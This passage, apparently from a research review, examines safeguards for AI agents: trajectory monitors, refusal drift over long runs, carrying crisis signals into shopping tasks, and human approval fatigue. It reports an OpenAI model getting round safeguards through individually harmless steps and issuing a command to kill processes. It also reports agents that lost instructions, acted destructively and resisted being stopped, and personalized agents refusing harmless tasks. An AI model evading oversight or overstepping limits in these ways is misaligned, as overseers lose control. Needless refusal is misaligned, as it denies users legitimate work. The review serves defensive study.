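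VANGUARD was much less successful at detecting attacks early. When it could read only the first quarter of each LPS-Bench run, 49.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 33.2% for another guard, Qwen3Guard. The success rate against VANGUARD fell to 27.9% when it could read half of the run and 15.1% when it could read three quarters. A late warning can still prevent harm if it comes before the dangerous action, but a person would have less time to investigate.

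On AgentDojo, the agent completed 68% of harmless tasks both with VANGUARD and with no guard, so false alarms apparently did little to reduce task completion there. The main results for the other three benchmarks cover only attack success, so they don't measure how much legitimate long-running work VANGUARD would interrupt.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives the most detailed account of trajectory monitoring in real use. It describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some of its staff access and monitored how the model was used. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. It sometimes got round a safeguard, once through a series of steps that each looked acceptable on its own. OpenAI's evaluations before deployment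 had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access.

OpenAI then turned the incidents into new evaluations and trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can resume the work if the alarm was false.

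OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and that its reviewers judged all the misses as low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The account doesn't give a catch rate, a false alarm rate or the number of cases. OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, so there was sometimes nothing to catch. OpenAI also retrained the model at the same time, so its better behaviour since then may be due as much to the training as to the monitor.

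The label "low severity" should also be read with some care. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on a machine. The command timed out before it took effect and did no damage, but the monitor had missed an action that could have destroyed work in progress. OpenAI describes the first version of its safeguards as deliberately conservative and has since adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false alarms were common enough to be a nuisance.

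### Refusals and instructions over long runs

An outside monitor matters more if the agent's own restraint weakens during a long run. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Refusals Fail* by adding up to 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of other text to the context of harmful tasks from AgentHarm. When random text followed the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about the drop, giving a final rate of about 10% in the abstract and half the original level in the results section. GPT-5's stayed high throughout.

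These changes are hard to interpret as changes in caution. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. A model that refuses less but can no longer complete a task is not necessarily more dangerous. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. Random text is also a poor substitute for the history of a real agent run, and the models date from 2025. Still, the experiment shows that a refusal rate measured on short prompts may not hold for long ones, and that it can be either too high or too low.

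Instructions can also disappear altogether when an agent's context fills up and its software replaces earlier messages with a summary, a process called compaction. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, warn that the summary may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". They cite a 2026 report of incidents in which agents lost such instructions, took destructive actions and resisted attempts to stop them. This second-hand account doesn't show how often compaction causes such failures, but the mechanism is plausible and requires no attacker. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and reports that training improved this.

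If the payroll user says at the start that nothing may leave the company, a rule that separate software stores outside the agent's context will still apply after compaction. A model that reads the whole trajectory is less dependable, because it may itself lose track of details in a very long text. It would also need the original messages, not the agent's summary of them.

### The cost of recording and reviewing

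Rereading the whole trajectory at every step takes much more computation as runs get longer. Suppose a run has 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. A monitor that reads only the latest step reads 100,000 tokens in total, while one that rereads everything at each step reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million. Checking after every tenth step would reduce this to 550,000, but the agent could take nine actions between checks. Reusing computation from earlier checks would reduce the computation needed, but the monitor would still have to take the same number of tokens into account.

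Waiting for the monitor also slows the agent down. In a comparison by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-4o took about 1.2 seconds to judge a plan, which would add two minutes to a run of 100 steps. NEXUS took about 0.2 milliseconds but was less accurate. SafetyDrift's lookup is faster still, but its published speed appears to leave out the time a language model needs to classify about 15% of steps. Hossain and colleagues suggest combining a fast filter with a language model as judge, much as Anthropic does with its constitutional classifiers, but any pattern the filter missed would never reach the judge.

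Srikumar and Nguyen consider a bank that uses agents to check new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that storing a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, though they give no figure. Even a bank willing to pay might not get the full record, because different companies hold parts of it and do not share them. The logs would also contain clients' personal data, so the bank would have to decide who may read them and how long to keep them.

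Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring agents according to risk, so that one that checks loan applications is monitored more than one that summarises meeting notes. They also point to cybersecurity, where companies made logging affordable by recording only a sample of network traffic, such as one packet in every 1,000. Sampling works less well for harm that builds up over several steps. A company that logged a random tenth of its agents' tool calls would capture both the reading of the payroll file and the later email in only about 1% of runs. It would do better to keep complete records of its riskiest agents and a short summary, such as SafetyDrift's three values, for the rest.

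Someone also has to review the alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen report that staff in security operations centres face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% experience burnout. An alarm about a trajectory may take longer to resolve than one about a single action, because the reviewer has to work out how the earlier steps led to the later one. At the bank, the reviewer would also need to know enough about lending to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one.

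## Should a warning sign in a conversation follow the user into an agent task?

There is a reasonable case for letting a serious warning sign follow the user into an agent task for a short time, provided that it leads the agent to ask a question rather than refuse. The evidence is indirect, because no published study appears to have measured how an agent handles a request from a user who earlier showed signs of crisis in a conversation. In the closest experiment, agents that were told the user had a mental health condition tended to refuse both harmful and harmless tasks more often.

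### An order for whisky

Safeguards on an agent task can miss a warning sign if they don't receive the earlier conversation in which it appeared. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has been drinking heavily and sees no reason to go on, and the chatbot gives him the number of a crisis line. The next afternoon, he asks the same company's shopping agent to order four bottles of whisky for delivery that evening. A filter that checks only the request would not flag it, because many people place an order like this before a party. A rule on the payment tool might check the price and the buyer's age, and a monitor that tracks risk within one agent run starts with an empty record.

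Access to that fact might not be enough. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a clinical viewpoint on chatbot safety, describes a test in which a user mentions losing a job and asks for a list of tall bridges. GPT-5 received both in one message, along with an instruction to act as a therapist, and answered with the list. A shopping agent would likewise have to recognise that the earlier conversation is relevant to the order.

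### What the company would have to store

The company would need some record of the first conversation, such as a short note giving the type of concern, its apparent severity, the date and an expiry date. A full transcript would let a later model interpret the man's words directly, but it would reveal far more if it leaked. The company could keep the note separate from the memory that the agent uses for personalisation. When the agent proposes the order, the safeguard on the purchase tool would check the separate store for a relevant, current note and receive only a yes or no. Neither the retailer nor an employer that pays for the account would need to learn anything. The man should be able to read the note and dispute it.

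It is harder to say how long the note should last. One day would cover this order, but Morrin reports that some users deteriorate over days or weeks. That is a reason to keep notes longer, although doing so leaves more people with outdated or mistaken ones.

The system also needs a response to a "yes". The table sets out four possibilities.

| Response | What the agent does | Cost if the note is wrong |
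|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks how he is and whether he still wants the order | A moment's annoyance or embarrassment |
| Delay | Holds the order until the next day | A party without whisky |
| Referral | Offers a crisis line, or help in contacting someone he trusts | He may feel watched |
| Refusal | Declines to place the order | He loses an ordinary service |

Refusing may be less safe than it looks, because he could still buy the whisky in a shop and the agent would have ended the contact. Morrin points out that people often improve during supported contact with crisis lines, and that imposed endings in psychotherapy are associated with worse outcomes. This doesn't prove that a chatbot's refusal does harm, but *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review, describes users who felt abandoned after a model abruptly ended a high-risk conversation.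 Asking a question and then offering a referral therefore seems a better default.

### What companies carry over now

ChatGPT already carries some warning signs from one chat to another. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", which are short factual notes, written by a model trained for safety reasoning, about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for an unspecified "limited time" and says they do not serve as general memory. ChatGPT can use a summary to de-escalate, withhold details or suggest safer alternatives. The announcement concerns chat replies and does not mention agent tasks.

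In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so if the 39% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could affect every conversation that uses it.

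OpenAI can also alert another person. Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk* explains how this works for adults who opt in:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated systems later detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
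3. Trained staff review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they confirm the concern, the contact receives a short alert without any transcript.

For teenagers with linked accounts, the alerts go to parents, but they do not always arrive, according to a report covered in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). Meta has announced a similar alert for parents whose teenagers repeatedly search Instagram for suicide-related terms.

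Anthropic has published tests of how Claude handles suicide and self-harm over several turns (apparently 15, according to Morrin). Those tests measure behaviour within a conversation, so they don't show whether a warning sign should carry over to a later agent task.

### A disclosure in the user's profile

The experiment closest to the whisky case is *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026). Yildirim gave eight models the 176 harmful tasks in AgentHarm and their harmless counterparts. Each task came in three versions. The first had no information about the user. The second began with a short bio of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and travel. The third added one sentence to the bio: "I have a mental health condition."

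The table gives average task scores for some of the models. A model scores higher when it completes more of the task, so a low score is good on harmful tasks and bad on harmless ones.

| Tasks | Model | No bio | Bio | Bio with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 46.9% | 45.1% |
| Harmful | DeepSeek 3.2 | 38.9% | 32.1% | 29.2% |
| Harmful | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.7% | 11.3% | 9.7% |
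| Harmless | GPT-5.2 | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Harmless | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2% | 54.6% | 51.4% |
| Harmless | Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |

The harmless rows include some of the largest drops, and GPT-5-mini stayed near 75% in all three versions. In every row, more than half of the drop came from the ordinary bio. The disclosure usually added a modest further drop, but this was often not statistically significant after Yildirim corrected for multiple comparisons.

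It is odd that an agent becomes more cautious when told that a user likes films. One possible explanation is the finding in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) that ordinary earlier context makes agents safer even when it is unrelated to safety. Part of the apparent effect of personal information may therefore come from having any text before the request.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the extra caution was a poor trade. Compared with no bio, the bio with the disclosure raised refusals of harmful tasks from 94.3% to 95.5%, or about 2 more tasks out of 176, but it raised refusals of harmless tasks from 27.8% to 46.0%, or about 32 more. In some models, a short prompt telling the model to comply was also enough to defeat the extra caution. With that prompt, DeepSeek refused nothing in any version and scored above 83% on the harmful tasks.

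Yildirim's experiment differs from the whisky case in two ways. The disclosure is a sentence in the prompt, not something the model learned in an earlier chat. The experiment also has no tasks that are harmless for most people but risky for the user who made the disclosure. AgentHarm's harmful tasks are malicious, so an agent should refuse them whoever is asking.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does include such tasks. In one example, a user with alcohol use disorder asks a shopping agent for bottles of Heineken. The 18 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, had the user's profile and should have refused. On average, they refused 43.1% of risky questions but only 9.9% of risky agent instructions. But the two sets contained different requests, and the researchers scored short written replies rather than purchases, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect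 of agent mode.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8% of the risky requests. It refused about 30% of the requests that came with a harmless profile, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record. When the researchers told it to first work out what the user should avoid, it refused 83.5% of the risky requests and about 25% of those with a harmless profile. The same method helped the other models much less on average.

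The benchmark's standard is also debatable, because it counts an agent as unsafe if it helps someone with depression buy margarita ingredients, which many adults with depression would consider their own business. A direct test of transfer could avoid this problem by giving agents the same order after an ordinary chat, after a chat that mentions a past diagnosis, and after one that shows an acute crisis. It would count questions, delays and referrals as well as refusals.

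### Scoring how a conversation drifts

A company must also decide when a conversation deserves a note. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, study what they call conversational risk accumulation, in which every turn looks acceptable but the conversation as a whole becomes harmful. After each turn, their framework calculates three signals:

- how far the conversation has drifted from the user's first stated aim
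- how much sensitive information it has accumulated
- how quickly the model's refusals are declining

The simplest version scales each signal to between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average:

risk = α × drift + β × accumulation + γ × decline in refusals, where α + β + γ = 1.

With equal weights, signals of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 give a risk of 0.6. The software intervenes when the risk passes a set threshold.

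Mishra and colleagues tested this on eight-turn conversations, pairing harmful ones with harmless ones on the same topic. Matching the length matters because in an older dataset every gradual attack had three turns and every comparison conversation had one, so a detector could score perfectly by counting turns. On a reworded version of the new benchmark, the weighted average scored only about 0.60, not much better than guessing (0.5), so they recommend a small trained network that uses the same kinds of signals.

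The network scored 0.919 on 972 conversations that included attacks written by people, compared with 0.695 for Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard, which read the whole transcript, scored 0.997. The attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, so some of these scores may reflect differences in style. On this evidence, a detector benefits from the history but does not need explicit drift scores to use it. The network has the advantage of giving a running score without rereading the conversation.

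The signals also fit the whisky case badly. Mishra and colleagues designed them to detect users who gradually extract prohibited material, and tested them within single conversations. The man did not wear down any refusals, and if he placed an order in a new session, that session would contain no earlier aim for the order to drift from.

### What stored memory does to an agent

If the company put the note into the agent's general memory, the note might cause other problems. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents become less safe as they accumulate ordinary memories. In one of their examples, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment, then includes them months later in a reply to another patient with diabetes.

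Counting such failures over time would be misleading because the work may change too. When the researchers ran an email agent on messages from Enron, violations rose as the company approached collapse, even for an agent with no memory. They therefore saved copies of the agent's memory at different stages and tested each copy on the same requests. For office assistants, they counted a failure only if the agent behaved safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

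Failures caused by memory tended to increase as more was stored, both in office assistants and in agents with access to files and credentials. Shuffling the order of past tasks made little difference, so their content seems to matter more than their order. The researchers suggest that safety instructions lose influence as memory grows. If they are right, an agent could easily leak or overlook a crisis note stored in a large general memory.

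They also built a monitor that examines the retrieved memories before the agent answers. It caught 97.0% and 98.4% of failures in two tests. It could remove the risky items, run the agent without memory or send the case for verification. These rates do not measure false alarms, and the tests did not include crisis notes. Still, checking memories at retrieval would suit crisis notes, because it could keep them out of tasks where they are irrelevant.

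A mistaken note is a separate danger. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that stored memory can become "silently authoritative", meaning a system later treats a passing remark as established fact. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models a mix of correct and misleading memories. In the question-answering tasks, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 88.9% of the time in the first round. Safety instructions reduced this to 72.2%, and a tool for correcting memories reduced it to 58.9%. The researchers designed these cases to mislead, so the rates don't describe normal use. They do suggest that telling an agent to treat its memory with caution is not enough.

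### A second safeguard in a mental health app

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the researchers work for its maker, Slingshot AI. Ash has two safeguards. Its chat model responds to signs of suicide or self-harm with crisis resources, and a separate classifier looks for the same signs.

A language model used as a judge flagged 800 of the conversations. The classifier had already detected 456 of these, so clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed signs of suicide or self-harm in 80. The classifier had missed at least 15% of the real cases among the flagged conversations (80 of at most 536). The chat model had still given crisis resources in 77 of those 80. Both safeguards failed in the other three, which all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

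This is good evidence that the chat model compensates when the classifier misses warning signs. But the audit can't show how many people the classifier helped after the chat model missed the signs, because clinicians did not review the conversations that the classifier had detected. A developer would want to know that number before adding a classifier.

Clinicians also reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the system had labelled them. They found six real cases, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues calculate that both safeguards fail in at most about 0.5% of all conversations. But six cases are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 46% among people actually at risk.

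Two details are relevant to whether signals should carry over between sessions. One user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later mentioned only the symbols, the classifier did not react, because it lacked the explanation. In one of the three failures, the user had received crisis resources seven days before the failure and received them again three days after it. A system with a record of the earlier conversation would have had reason to offer them at the time of the failure too.

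### Privacy, stigma and false alarms

Privacy is the most obvious objection, since assistants are poor at keeping stored facts in their proper context. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on whether they brought up memories where they did not belong, and found a median failure rate of 53%. OpenAI responds by limiting what it stores, how long it keeps it and when ChatGPT may use it. A separate store that returns only a yes or no would go further, because the shopping agent would never receive the details and so could not repeat them. But the company would still hold the note, and an attacker or a court might obtain it.

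Stigma is harder to prevent through design. People have long stereotyped those with mental illness as dangerous, and Yildirim cites research in which language models reproduced such stereotypes. Yildirim does not claim that stigma caused the extra refusals, which could also reflect caution toward vulnerable users or a safety filter triggered by a keyword. In a smaller test on three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect, so some of the caution may be specific to mental health. Whatever the cause, people who disclose a mental health condition could receive worse service on harmless tasks.

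Recording a recent event instead of a diagnosis would reduce this problem. A note that a user "said on Tuesday night that he saw no reason to go on" can reasonably expire within days, while a note that he "has depression" might affect his purchases for years.

False alarms would be common even with an accurate detector, because acute crises are rare. In the random sample of Ash conversations, the judge wrongly flagged 5 of 594 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 0.8%. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* repeats OpenAI's figure that more than a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users express suicidal thoughts. If a detector with the judge's error rates assessed each user once a week, it would wrongly flag about 6.7 million people, or nearly seven for every real case. If each note lasted four weeks and the errors were independent, about 3% of users would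 have a false note at any time.

Proponents can reply that a false alarm matters little if it only leads to a gentle question. That argument is strong, but it does little to justify a refusal. Human review also helps with the most serious step, and OpenAI uses it before alerting a contact. But a "small team of specially trained people" could not review millions of cases a week, so OpenAI presumably reserves these alerts for much stronger signs and will miss some people.

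The last objection is that users may stop confiding in a chatbot if their words can affect what an agent will do for them. None of these studies measured how often that happens, though Morrin warns that users may disengage from safeguards they find intrusive. This would be a serious problem because the system depends on people saying how they feel, and Morrin notes that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

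Companies could disclose in advance what they store and let users opt in, as OpenAI does with Trusted Contact. This respects the user's choice but reaches fewer people. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that someone in crisis may find Trusted Contact difficult to set up. The man in the example would have had to turn on the safeguard before the night he needed it.

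## How much does human approval add?

Human approval adds little when it consists of a long stream of routine prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 people, participants stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, while an action classifier stopped about nine in ten of the same commands. People did better in a smaller experiment that used fewer prompts in plainer language. The evidence favours asking people less often, about larger decisions and irreversible actions, but no published experiment appears to have tested all of this together.

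### When a person can step in

Human oversight of an agent takes four main forms, shown here for the payroll assistant.

| Form | When the person acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Before a single action | The employee allows or refuses one email |
| Plan review | Before the agent starts | The employee approves a list of steps and recipients |
| Live supervision | While the agent works | The employee watches the screen and can stop the agent |
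| Alert review | After a monitor raises an alarm | A security analyst examines an email that the monitor flagged |

Live supervision seems to be uncommon, even among experts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, most of whom never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked. They gave agents small tasks and reviewed the code afterwards. Reviewing afterwards is reasonable for code, because a developer can reject a bad change before anyone uses it, but it can't prevent a command from deleting a database. The interviews date from mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

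### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In its August study, Anthropic compared auto mode's classifier with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

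| | People | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89.0%) |
| Miss rate | 86.4% | 11.0% |
| Commands that only this side blocked | 6 | 800 |

People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's blocking rate stayed the same.

With so many testers, chance cannot explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the human rate is roughly 12% to 16%. The setting is a more serious concern. Anthropic was testing its own product, and a destructive command threatened nothing the testers cared about because they were not working on their own code. A developer might recognise immediately that a command would erase her own project. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic also gives no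 false alarm rates for this experiment, so we cannot tell how much harmless work each side would have stopped.

The decline over a session looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to prompts as they see more of them. But each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different testers, and Anthropic does not explain how it chose when the command appeared. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts and may be overrepresented in the late group. Fatigue during the session also explains little of the overall result. If testers had kept catching commands at the early rate, they would still have missed about 83% of them instead of 86%. Many may have arrived with careless habits or not understood what the command would do.

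Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic had not randomly assigned users to a mode, and the flagging may have selected different kinds of session in each, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

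### Fewer prompts in plainer language

An independent experiment found people more attentive. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant for one day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip. Seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Each person used one of three systems:

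- The first system asked about every action.
- In the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person.
- In the third, people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money.

| | Asked every time | Model chose what to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
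| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, over four times the rate in Anthropic's study. This could be because the prompts described each action in ordinary words, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third proposed something the user had not requested. Some approvals were also not really mistakes. Of the 34 people who saw every prompt, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

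Yan's results also suggest that fewer prompts alone don't make people careful. The model in the second system referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so every miss was a human decision. Yet people who received 10 prompts blocked no more than those who received 18. A session this short may not cause much fatigue, so the experiment can't show what would happen over weeks of use.

The users' own rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This postponed the decision, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants reported a strong sense of control in all three systems, so feeling in control is poor evidence of being protected.

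### What a 97% approval rate means

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company suggests that many are approving by reflex, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The approval rate alone cannot show whether users are careless. If 2 of every 1,000 prompts proposed something harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of prompts and someone who never read them would approve 100%, both higher than the actual rate. To measure carelessness, researchers need to know how many harmful requests people approve, which the tester study was designed to find out.

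Surveys provide some direct evidence of inattention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to approve everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". These are self-reports, so respondents may have overstated how careful they are.

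Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate for the other developers was 67%, which is not a statistically clear difference. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more freely.

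Too many prompts can also lead people to switch the safeguard off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some time bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Without a classifier, these users may have no check at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had allowed every action in advance. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains. Reports of failures can't show how often approval works, but closer attention alone would not solve the problem of unclear prompts.

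### Asking about plans

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives them something they can judge, such as whether the agent has understood the task, and it arrives before they have spent an hour clicking through prompts. It also replaces many small questions with one larger one. The difference in rejection rates is the main reason to think people should make fewer, larger decisions.

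The comparison is limited because a user may reject a plan for being too complicated or solving the wrong problem. The 39% therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not that they detect danger in them. Other evidence on plans is mixed. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of oversight with 48 participants who supervised agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people worked from a plan, but the plan was less helpful for correcting a problematic action once it became visible.

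A plan also describes only what the agent intends to do. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers relied heavily on the plan when reviewing finished work and assumed the agent had followed it. If the payroll assistant reads a planted instruction after the employee has approved its plan, the approval gives no protection unless something holds the agent to the plan, such as software that blocks emails to any recipient the plan did not name.

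Larger decisions also take more skill to review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but not in ways that would have exposed the defects. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. They were already making an effort, so reducing fatigue would not have been enough to help them.

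*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. But if the sandbox has the wrong limits, the software will approve harmful commands without asking anyone.

### Does the agent ask when it should?

A person can refuse an action only if the agent or its software asks first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) tests this step. OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before it completes actions with outside effects, such as making a purchase or sending an email. The agent asked before 91.0% of the relevant actions. OpenAI considers this an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. The rates were higher for critical actions:

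- 100.0% for financial transactions
- 100.0% for changes to permissions, such as who can open a document
- 99.9% for high-stakes messages

OpenAI also gave the agent eight tasks with a high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake, and the agent shared nothing without confirmation. With only eight tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 37%.

These figures measure whether the agent asks for confirmation, not whether people answer well. They also depend on the model's behaviour. In a coding tool, ordinary software can issue the prompt, but a model that has learned to ask may stop asking if a planted instruction takes control of it. In OpenAI's separate tests of planted instructions in a visual browser, the agent resisted only 67% of attacks that told it to fetch sensitive data and send it out. The card does not report how often the agent asked for confirmation during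 those attacks.

OpenAI added live supervision partly for this reason. "Watch Mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation while it was using the visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a bank account. This can keep the user at the screen, but they may still miss a problem. The card describes the product at its launch in July 2025, so the rates may not apply to later versions.

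### Reviewing alerts

Reviewing alarms takes much less human time than approving every action. In the earlier example of 10,000 tool calls a week, the safeguard raised 109 alarms, 9 of them real. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about nine hours. Approving all 10,000 calls at ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours. But about eleven in twelve alarms are false, so a reviewer may get used to dismissing them and miss a real one.

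Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts in security centres routinely miss critical signals. None of these studies measured how accurately people review alerts about agents. The closest evidence is the ScopeJudge data, in which professional testers disagreed on 12% of tool calls even though labelling them was their task. People would therefore make some errors even without fatigue.

Once an action has run, an alert can only limit the damage. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. Reviewers also need records of what the agent did. Only 41 of the 203 developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

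### Actions that nobody can undo

The case for keeping human approval is strongest when an action can't be reversed. An alert or a later review can't restore a deleted database that has no backup, so a useful check has to come before the deletion. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue for placing checkpoints before consequential actions that are hard to reverse, because a checkpoint after a payment or a message "records consent too late". Such actions should also be rare enough for a person to consider each one properly.

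A person may also know things that no classifier receives, such as whether a backup exists or whether a new recipient has just joined the finance department. Developers seem to want a say in such cases. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

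People in the tester study approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands they were shown, so a high-stakes action apparently does not attract attention when its prompt looks like all the others. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one way to separate high-stakes actions from the rest. Software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the remainder to a person. It sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. If it misclassifies a dangerous action as low-risk, it will allow the action without asking anyone.

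The approval prompt should show the consequence of an action as well as the command. For the payroll assistant, it could show the outside address and warn that the email contains salaries and cannot be recalled. Where possible, ordinary software rather than the agent should supply these facts, because an agent under an attacker's control could describe the email misleadingly. Li, Dai and colleagues call this kind of attack "agent-mediated deception" in *Are You Sure?* (2026).

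Developers can also make more actions reversible. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel an action, or a chance to undo it afterwards. A company could hold outgoing email for ten minutes, or keep deleted files in a recovery folder for a month. The employee would then need to approve fewer actions, and a careless approval would do less harm.

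## What happens when several safeguards are combined?

Combining safeguards prevents more harm only to the extent that each catches harmful actions the others miss. In Anthropic's tester study, which gave people and a classifier the same dangerous commands, people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Each safeguard that can block an action by itself also tends to add false alarms. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how much protection a system gives.

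### The arithmetic of layers

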